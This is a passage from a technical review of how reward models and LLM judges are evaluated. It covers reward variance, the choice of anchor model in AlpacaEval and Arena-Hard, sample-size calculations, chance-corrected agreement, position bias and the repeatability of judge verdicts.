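Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), with V averaged over the training prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. They also prove that, for simple policies like the one in the example, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The researchers report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory, including for GRPO, which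 in its usual form rescales rewards within each group of answers.

High variance alone doesn't ensure a better policy, since a reward model that confidently prefers bad answers will make the policy worse faster. But the argument helps explain why best-of-N and reinforcement learning can rank reward models differently. X and Y would both pick answer A out of the three, so they are equally good for best-of-N. The same reward model can also have high variance on one policy's answers and low variance on another's, which could explain the lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

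### Ranking errors that do no harm

Ordinary accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that some mistakes hardly affect training and others speed it up. A wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer. A wrong score below the policy's current average reward usually has little effect too, because training lowers that answer's probability anyway.

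A reward error can help if it keeps the policy from getting stuck on a mediocre answer. In one simulation, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre but much more likely answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. With correct rewards, the policy first puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer and keeps it there for a long time. If the mediocre answer is wrongly given −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Similarly, a middling score for a bad but likely answer can slow training even if the best answer still scores highest.

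The paper uses this to define harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose the policy's average reward on a prompt is 0.3, and the reward model gives the chosen answer 0.1 and the rejected answer 0.2. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the rejected answer scored 0.5, both measures would count an error. Harm-aware accuracy requires sampling answers from the policy, which takes far less compute than training it.

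To test harm-aware accuracy, the researchers trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to answers that the policy was unlikely to write didn't consistently improve the prediction. Anyone who chose a reward model by harm-aware accuracy would still often miss the best one.

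### Agreement across prompts and choices within one

Researchers sometimes evaluate a scorer by correlating its ratings with reference ratings over a whole dataset. This can be misleading even for best-of-N, where accuracy benchmarks predict performance well. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a judge rates them 85 and 90. Two answers to a hard prompt have qualities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge rates them 30 and 35. The overall correlation is 0.97 because the judge rates the answers to the easy prompt much higher, but it picks the worse answer to each prompt.

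Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-rated answer won, with ties broken at random. The main measure was recovery:

recovery = (judge's result − random result) / (best possible result − random result)

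For example, if random choice gave an average quality of 0.70 and perfect choice gave 0.80, a judge whose picks averaged 0.75 would have a recovery of 50%.

GPT-5's ratings had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21.0%, and GPT-5 found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. When Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's ratings, and these differences don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

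Ties added to the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got equal ratings. Stronger judges recovered more. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and a recovery of 69.4%, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.23 and 18.6%. All five judges in that test had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

Pairwise accuracy avoids the first problem, since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. It can still be misleadingly high if many pairs are easy. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, and agreement on the direction of untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar answers.

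When there were only two answers, asking for a direct comparison recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's separate ratings tied 59.8% of the time, and recovery was 21.1%. When GPT-5 was given both answers and asked to pick the better one, it tied 3.9% of the time and recovery rose to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflates the absolute figures. On the 3,662 pairs with tied ratings but unequal reference scores, GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so direct comparison could often detect a difference that didn't show in the ratings.

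Comparisons had no advantage in a small best-of-4 test in which the judge compared every pair of answers. With GPT-4.1-mini and 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for comparisons and 26.2% for separate ratings. With GPT-5 and 40 prompts, it was 68.6% for comparisons and 79.8% for separate ratings. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Recovery with GPT-5's ratings was so much higher here than in the main experiment that the two tests must differ in difficulty or labels, and 40 prompts are too few to show which format is better.

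## How does a judge compare trained policies, and does the opponent matter?

In the usual test, a judge compares each policy's answers with those of one fixed opponent, the anchor model, on several hundred prompts. The choice of anchor matters a good deal, and a very strong one gives the least reliable ranking. Even with a good anchor, the standard benchmarks have too few prompts to confirm differences of a few points. With only two or three policies, it is usually better to compare them directly with each other.

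### From prompts to a score

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are two benchmarks that work this way. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions from older test sets. The policy answers each one, and the software pairs its answer with a stored answer from the anchor, which in the current version is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the software scores the policy's answer by the probability that the judge assigns to preferring it, so an answer preferred with 80% probability earns 0.8 of a win instead of a full win. The win rate is the average score over all instructions, and by default the software adjusts it for answer length. A run takes a few minutes and costs less than $10.

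Arena-Hard uses more demanding prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) grouped 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and the researchers sampled 500 prompts from the high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own solution first, then gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair in both orders to offset position bias, so evaluating a policy takes 1,000 verdicts and costs about $20.

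The original anchor was GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023. Version 2 has 500 hard prompts, with o3-mini as the anchor, and 250 creative-writing prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists results for the hard prompts. o3-mini scores 50.0 with a margin of error of zero, because a model's win rate against itself is defined as 50%. GPT-4.1 mini, whose answers were compared with o3-mini's, scores 51.3 with a margin of about 2.3 points.

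Arena-Hard turns the verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the same rule that links a reward model's scores to preference labels. When every comparison involves the same anchor, this changes the scale but not the order. With the anchor's score set to 0, a policy with win rate w gets the score

s = ln(w / (1 − w))

In the invented example at the start, method A's policy won 40% of its comparisons with the anchor and method B's won 42%. Their scores are −0.405 and −0.323, a gap of 0.083, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that method B's answers would win 1 / (1 + e^−0.083) = 52.1% of direct comparisons with method A's.

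Arena-Hard uses bootstrapping to get a margin of error. It draws a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the scores. It does this 100 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of a policy's scores is that policy's confidence interval.

### What reward-model papers report

*RRC* is a typical recent example. It tests ways of turning a generative reward model's verdicts into rewards, and evaluates the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2 and WildBench, along with two tests of knowledge and mathematics. WildBench has no anchor in this setup, because the judge rates each answer separately. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before it answers, trained with reward models of the same size:

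| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Score from a reward model with a head | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Probability of a generative model's verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins against eight stored answers, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

The evaluation changed the usual benchmark setup, with GPT-5 as the final judge and GPT-4-1106-preview instead of o3-mini as the anchor on both pairwise tests, so the 11.2 can't be compared with Arena-Hard v2 scores from elsewhere. Other papers on reward modelling use different setups. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) and *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) both report AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard, with GPT-4-0314 as the Arena-Hard anchor and GPT-4.1 as the judge. *RLBFF* (2025) reports MT-Bench,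 WildBench and Arena-Hard v2.

### What a single anchor saves and what it assumes

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For 22 models and 750 prompts, comparing every pair takes 231 × 750 = 173,250 comparisons. Comparing 21 of the models with the remaining one, the anchor, takes 15,750. Adding a 23rd model takes another 750 comparisons if models are compared only with the anchor, and 16,500 if every pair is compared.

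The saving depends on transitivity, the assumption that if the judge prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B, it would also prefer A to B. This can fail if the judge uses different criteria in different comparisons. Suppose it compares three answers to a question about a software bug. It prefers A to B because A finds the cause, B to C because B includes a working fix, and C to A because C is easier to follow. If C is the anchor, B beats it and A loses to it, so B ranks above A even though the judge prefers A to B in a direct comparison.

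### How often verdicts form a cycle

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for inconsistent verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts on a set of three models were inconsistent for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good.

Most of these cases are milder than a cycle. The researchers counted a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they called the result inconsistent if A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. A judge with no contradictory preferences could easily produce this pattern when the differences are small. When every verdict had to be a win or a loss, so that only true cycles counted, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 2.9%, or at most 23 of the 805 instructions.

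Nearly all the inconsistencies also involved position bias. For the three closely matched models, swapping the order of the answers left all three verdicts unchanged on 217 instructions, and only one of these had inconsistent verdicts. The other 67 inconsistent cases came from instructions on which at least one verdict depended on the order. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order, but inconsistent cases rose from 68 to 153, and true cycles from 23 to 47. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and these rates may not hold for current judges.

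The cycles mostly disappear when results are combined over a whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models in every pairing, using both orders and two calls per order, and found no cycle in the overall win rates. When they kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

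Smaller departures from transitivity remained in the full data. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. An error of four points hardly matters when the models are far apart, but many papers on reward models report gains of about that size.

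The researchers also ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model as the anchor once. Between any two of these rankings, an average of 61% of the models kept the same position. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, some nearly equal models would trade places by chance. A ranking based on comparisons between all pairs of models agreed slightly better with human votes on Chatbot Arena than the ordinary AlpacaEval ranking did (a rank correlation of 96.4% versus 95.0%). The researchers propose a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength, so that placing one model among 20 takes about five opponents instead of 19.

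Generative reward models produce cycles too. *RRC* includes a step that resolves them by keeping the preferences with the most votes. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by 0.6 points in one setting and 1.9 in another, and both drops are small enough to be noise.

### Which models make good anchors

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of anchors in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2, 866,250 comparisons in all. For each judge, they ranked the models using only the comparisons with one anchor, then checked the result against the ranking from all pairs and the human ranking on Chatbot Arena.

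They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between rankings. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The table gives the highest value for any anchor and the value for o3, the strongest of the 22 models.

| Judge | Best anchor, against all pairs | o3, against all pairs | Best anchor, against people | o3, against people |
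|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

o3 was the worst anchor for every judge on both measures. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, put 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order, and o3 put 21 in the wrong order. With GPT-OSS 120B, o3 got 39 wrong.

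Anchors from the middle of the ranking generally did best, but the evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models according to DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, was the second-worst anchor, or tied for second worst, under three judges, but was better than average under the two GPT-OSS judges. The anchor that best matched the all-pairs ranking often differed from the one that best matched people.

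On AlpacaEval, the researchers repeated the test with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo Preview, the benchmark's default anchor, had the second-lowest τ, at 0.782. Falcon 40B, a weak older model, had the lowest, at 0.600. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B reached 0.964.

A strong anchor is bad at distinguishing models because it beats nearly all of them, and two models that both lose to it look the same. If an anchor faces 20 models on one prompt, beating 10 and losing to 10, the verdicts separate 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 possible pairs. If it beats 19 and loses to one, they separate only 19. In the experiment, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

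Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and five possible verdicts, an average of 45% of prompts were informative when o3 was the anchor, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the best anchor on this measure. At around 600 prompts, the average anchor matched the human ranking about as well as the all-pairs comparison did, but o3 still matched it much less closely.

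Whether a model is middling depends on the models under test. For 8-billion-parameter policies, GPT-4-1106-preview may be too strong. In *RRC*, the two policies that scored 7.8 and 11.2 on Arena-Hard v2 must both have lost on at least 81% of the prompts, if ties are ignored, so those prompts did not help distinguish one reward from the other. Checking a candidate anchor beforehand takes little compute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could identify the least informative anchors from 10 prompts and a handful of models.

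### How many prompts a small difference needs

Suppose one policy is better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. How many such prompts does a researcher need to detect this? The calculation uses two common standards: at most a 5% risk of declaring a winner when the policies are equal, and an 80% chance of noticing the difference when it is real. These correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations:

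n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 617

The benchmark needs 617 decided comparisons. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts are informative, so it needs 617 / 0.45, or 1,372 prompts. With the best anchor, 61% are informative and it needs 1,012. Arena-Hard v2 has 750 prompts, fewer than it needs with either anchor.

A test that uses the size of each win as well as its direction needs fewer prompts. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' simulation, it lowered the requirement from 1,143 prompts to 930 at an average rate of informative prompts, which is still more than the benchmark has. However, the figure of 617 is for a test that looks only for an improvement. If the test also allows for the new method being worse, the figure rises to 783.

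For plain wins and losses, an advantage of 55% to 45% on 45% of the prompts is a gap of 4.5 points in win rate, and many reported gains are smaller. The four policies in *EnGRICH* differed by at most 2.5 points on Arena-Hard v2's creative-writing prompts, or about six prompts out of 250. In the invented example, methods A and B differed by two points on 500 prompts. If the verdicts separated the two policies on 45% of prompts, the standard error of that gap would be about √(0.45 / 500), or 3 points, and detecting a true gap of two points would take about 7,000 prompts.

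*RRC*'s gain on Arena-Hard v2, from 7.8 to 11.2, amounts to 17 prompts out of 500. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.0 points. The same method gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 10.2 points for the gain on AlpacaEval 2, from 35.8 to 41.3. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower, because both policies answered the same prompts. The overall pattern is more convincing than either number, because rewards based on rankings beat rewards based on probabilities on AlpacaEval 2 in all six combinations of policy, reward-model size and reasoning mode. But those six results aren't independent, because they share the same prompts and judge.

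*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* averages three evaluation runs, which reduces the effect of random variation between those runs but not the uncertainty from using a limited set of prompts. None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs. Two policies trained with the same reward model and different random seeds can differ in quality, and training only one policy per method makes it impossible to separate this variation from the effect of the method.

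### When another policy is the better opponent

If the question is whether training helped at all, the natural opponent is the policy before training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this comparison to check its benchmark results. Four language-model judges preferred the trained policy on 56.7% to 62.0% of prompts and the original on fewer than 17%. By majority vote, human annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. The annotators weren't experts and the test was small, but the human result is easy to interpret as an improvement on about half the prompts and a decline on few.

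The starting policy is a less suitable opponent for choosing between two training methods. If both trained policies beat it on 90% of prompts, the comparison does little to show which is better, as with any weak anchor. It is then better to compare the two trained policies directly. *GOPO* (2026) uses GPT-5 to compare answers from a policy trained with its new algorithm against those of a GRPO policy trained for the same number of steps. In one experiment, GOPO reached the final GRPO policy's validation reward early, at step 125, and the GOPO policy from that step won 53% of comparisons with the final GRPO policy. In a summarization experiment, the corresponding figure was 50%, so GOPO had saved training steps but its answers were no better at that point.

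A direct comparison doesn't assume transitivity, and every prompt without a tie is informative. Detecting a 55% preference takes 617 decided prompts this way, instead of 1,372 prompts against o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison whenever a new method has an obvious rival, as long as the results aren't used to rank other pairs of models. For up to three models, they recommend comparing all pairs, because an outside anchor doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. The team with methods A and B compared each of its three policies with the anchor on 500 prompts, which took 1,500 comparisons. Comparing the three policies with one another would also have taken 1,500, and would have shown directly whether method B's policy beat method A's.

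Without a common anchor, the results mean little outside the paper. A 53% win rate against one laboratory's GRPO policy can't be compared with another laboratory's result. With many policies, a shared rating scale is a reasonable compromise. Raychev and colleagues pooled the checkpoints from eight training conditions and gave each checkpoint an Elo rating, the chess-style version of a Bradley-Terry score. The ratings showed some policies improving early and getting worse later, which a comparison of each policy's best checkpoint would have missed.

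## How reliable are a judge's verdicts?

The strongest judges tested in 2026 pick the correct answer on more than 90% of questions with checkable answers, and they rarely change a verdict when the two answers swap places. They match people's preferences much less closely, partly because people disagree with one another. A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly while favouring whichever answer comes first. Agreement with people, correctness, repeatability and sensitivity to order therefore need separate measurements.

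### Agreement with people, with and without luck

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early case for language models as judges. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six chatbots' answers to the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a person agreed on 85% of the comparisons in which both named a winner, while two people agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

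GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's 70% of the time when two chatbots were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal. Policies trained with rival reward models are usually closely matched, so 70% is the better guide to how reliable a verdict between them is.

Raw agreement also includes luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If two raters each choose the first answer half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. If they actually agree on 85%, κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

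Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. When nearly every item has the same label, a judge can agree with people most of the time and still get a low kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable chatbot behaviour, the judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test for social bias in conversations, the judge agreed with the human majority on 79% of labels, but kappa was 0.31. These figures imply chance agreement of about 54% in *EUDAIMONIA* and 70% in *DyMT-ESB*.

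### The gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the first RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points.

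More than half of the gap between the agreement figures and the kappas seems to come from ties. The agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, whereas the kappas use all three labels. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of one third, but with that value their formula gives a kappa of 0.78 for 85% agreement, while they report about 0.48.

With ties left out and 50% chance agreement, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, so the correction should lower the score by 1 − p_o. This prediction works well on the two benchmarks whose labels contain no ties, and badly on MT-Bench:

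| Benchmark | Average agreement | Predicted gap | Reported average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

The figures from Zheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties gives a kappa of 0.70, and its 66% agreement with ties gives about 0.49 if the three verdicts are equally common. Of the 36-point drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.49, 15 points come from correcting for chance and 21 from including ties. People also agree with one another less when ties are included, with kappa falling from 0.62 to about 0.45, so a judge with a kappa of 0.45 on all of MT-Bench does about as well as another person would.

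### Correctness on checkable questions

JudgeBench separates judges much more clearly than MT-Bench does. The 21 kappas span 60 points on JudgeBench and 13.5 on MT-Bench. Accuracy on JudgeBench ranges from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and guessing would give 50%.

The table shows seven of the judges. Repeatability is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can compare more than two runs. The last two columns give the share of pairs whose verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

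| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Changed after swap, MT-Bench | Changed after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 11% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 12% | 22% |
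| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 19% | 37% |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. MT-Bench ranks alone mean little, because neighbouring judges differ by only 0.6 points of kappa on average. But Llama's 66% accuracy on JudgeBench is far below the leaders', and its MT-Bench result did not predict this.

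The two benchmarks test different abilities. The JudgeBench paper argues that on hard questions, people short of time may favour a longer or more plausible answer over the correct one. A judge that imitates those preferences well can therefore be poor at finding errors. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited reasoning in models that have it built in, so the JudgeBench scores they report probably understate several judges' abilities. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 85% in their test and 93% with the rubric method described earlier.

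### Does the judge repeat itself?

A hosted model can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero, the setting that makes it choose its most probable next token. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 as the judge three times on the same stored answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard v2 prompts. The overall scores were close, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21% of prompts between any two runs.

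The score stayed stable because the changes largely cancelled out, with 56 prompts moving towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini between the first two runs. Most changes were on close comparisons. A rerun changed 43% of exact ties, but only about 5% of the outcomes with the clearest preferences. Even a one-point change in the score can affect a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. The three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models.

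Norman and colleagues found GPT-4.1 much more repeatable, with an alpha of 0.96 on MT-Bench, whereas the kappa between Yorke's runs was 0.76. The Arena-Hard judge reasons at length before its verdict, which gives small differences more chances to affect the outcome. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun. This consistency did not make it a better judge, and in one such setup the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4 points.

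A win rate over hundreds of prompts can tolerate random changes of this kind. They do more damage when each verdict becomes a training label, as in DPO. Asking several times and taking the majority helps only if the errors differ from run to run. If the errors of K votes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

times that of a single vote. Five independent votes cut the variance to 20%, but five votes with ρ = 0.95 cut it only to 96%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than independent errors would allow.

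### Does the verdict survive a swap?

Early judges showed severe position bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed them to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 for 24%, and both usually favoured the first answer otherwise. The test was deliberately hard, and people could not always tell the answers apart either.

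In the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, judges changed their verdicts on an average of 10% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. Most judges were less consistent on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent on it. Order should affect a judge less when it can work out the right answer and doesn't have to rely on other cues.

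A judge's verdict can change at random as well as from position bias. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B changed their verdicts about equally often on MT-Bench, but MiniMax had almost no overall lean towards either position, while Qwen had the strongest lean of all 21 judges. MiniMax was also one of the least repeatable judges, so many of its changes were probably random. Qwen was the most repeatable. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless, so Norman and colleagues want repeatability and position bias reported together.

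But their bias figures are hard to interpret. Qwen's reported position bias is 0.192, defined as how far one position's share of wins is from one half. Changed verdicts on 19% of pairs could move that share by at most 9.5 points, or 0.095, which is about half the reported figure. The reported figure may be the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, or ties may have affected it. The rates of changed verdicts don't have this problem.

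Showing every policy's answer in the same position can distort a comparison. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer on 19% of pairs and is fair on the rest. A policy that is as good as its opponent, but whose answer is always shown first, would win 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 59.5% of comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders removes this advantage, but it also turns many biased verdicts into ties, so fewer prompts help separate the policies.

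### Identical answers and reworded prompts

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) measured false preferences by showing judges two exact copies of an answer, which gave them no legitimate reason to prefer either. On 102 questions from RewardBench 2, two Qwen judges called a tie every time. In a later test on the same questions, gpt-oss-120b preferred one copy twice with one prompt and never with a stricter one.

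A judge that always calls a tie would get a perfect score on this test, so Usami and colleagues also paired each good answer with a worse one of similar length. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-32B picked the labelled answer 82% of the time. A prompt that required a clear advantage lowered that to 59%, mostly because the judge called more ties.

Passing the test with exact copies doesn't rule out position bias either. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank answers. When Usami and colleagues then gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it picked the same position in both orders on 58 of them.

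Small changes to the prompt can matter as well. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to a judge's instructions. They analysed the ratings with a model from educational testing, in which the probability that an answer of quality θ gets a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β_k))

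Each prompt version has its own α, which sets how sharply ratings respond to quality, and its own thresholds β_k. An answer's quality θ stays the same across versions, so the researchers can separate the effect of wording from real differences between answers. They required the spread of quality within each rating to vary by no more than 10% across prompts, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences. None of the seven judges, all from 2024 and 2025, met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for a summary's relevance, consistency and fluency, but not for its coherence.

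Studies that run each prompt only once can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt's wording. When Yorke told the Arena-Hard judge to put accuracy first, 27% of outcomes differed from those under the standard instructions. Rerunning the judge with unchanged instructions would be expected to produce about three quarters of that difference.

### Replacing the judge

Researchers regularly replace judges with newer ones, which can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues tested this on four sets of human-labelled or adversarial comparisons and ratings. They used four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases, and compared each model with the next in its series.

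Only two of the 18 steps tested from one model to a larger or newer one brought a statistically reliable gain. Both were from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion Qwen3 model. One of them raised the score from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading wrong answers. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, but some of the datasets were too small to detect modest gains, so the later models may have improved slightly. No judge was best on every dataset. Even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped.

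A more recent test shows how much the choice of judge can affect a ranking. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, each in both orders, and compared the results with the users' votes.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's τ with voters' ranking | Consistent after swap | Same result in three runs |
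|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 79% | 81% |

The two best judges ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of models differently from the voters, the next two 6, and GPT-6 Luna 15. The sample contains only votes for a winner, while the judges called ties on 12% to 22% of comparisons. This mismatch partly explains the low kappas, but not the imperfect ranking correlations.

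Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge when the order of the answers was swapped, but it agreed with Arena voters less than the smaller Haiku did. Lower agreement with voters doesn't make it less accurate. On JudgeBench, the older Opus 4.6 got 96% of pairs right and Haiku 4.5 got 83%. Haiku's preferences may be closer to those of Arena users.

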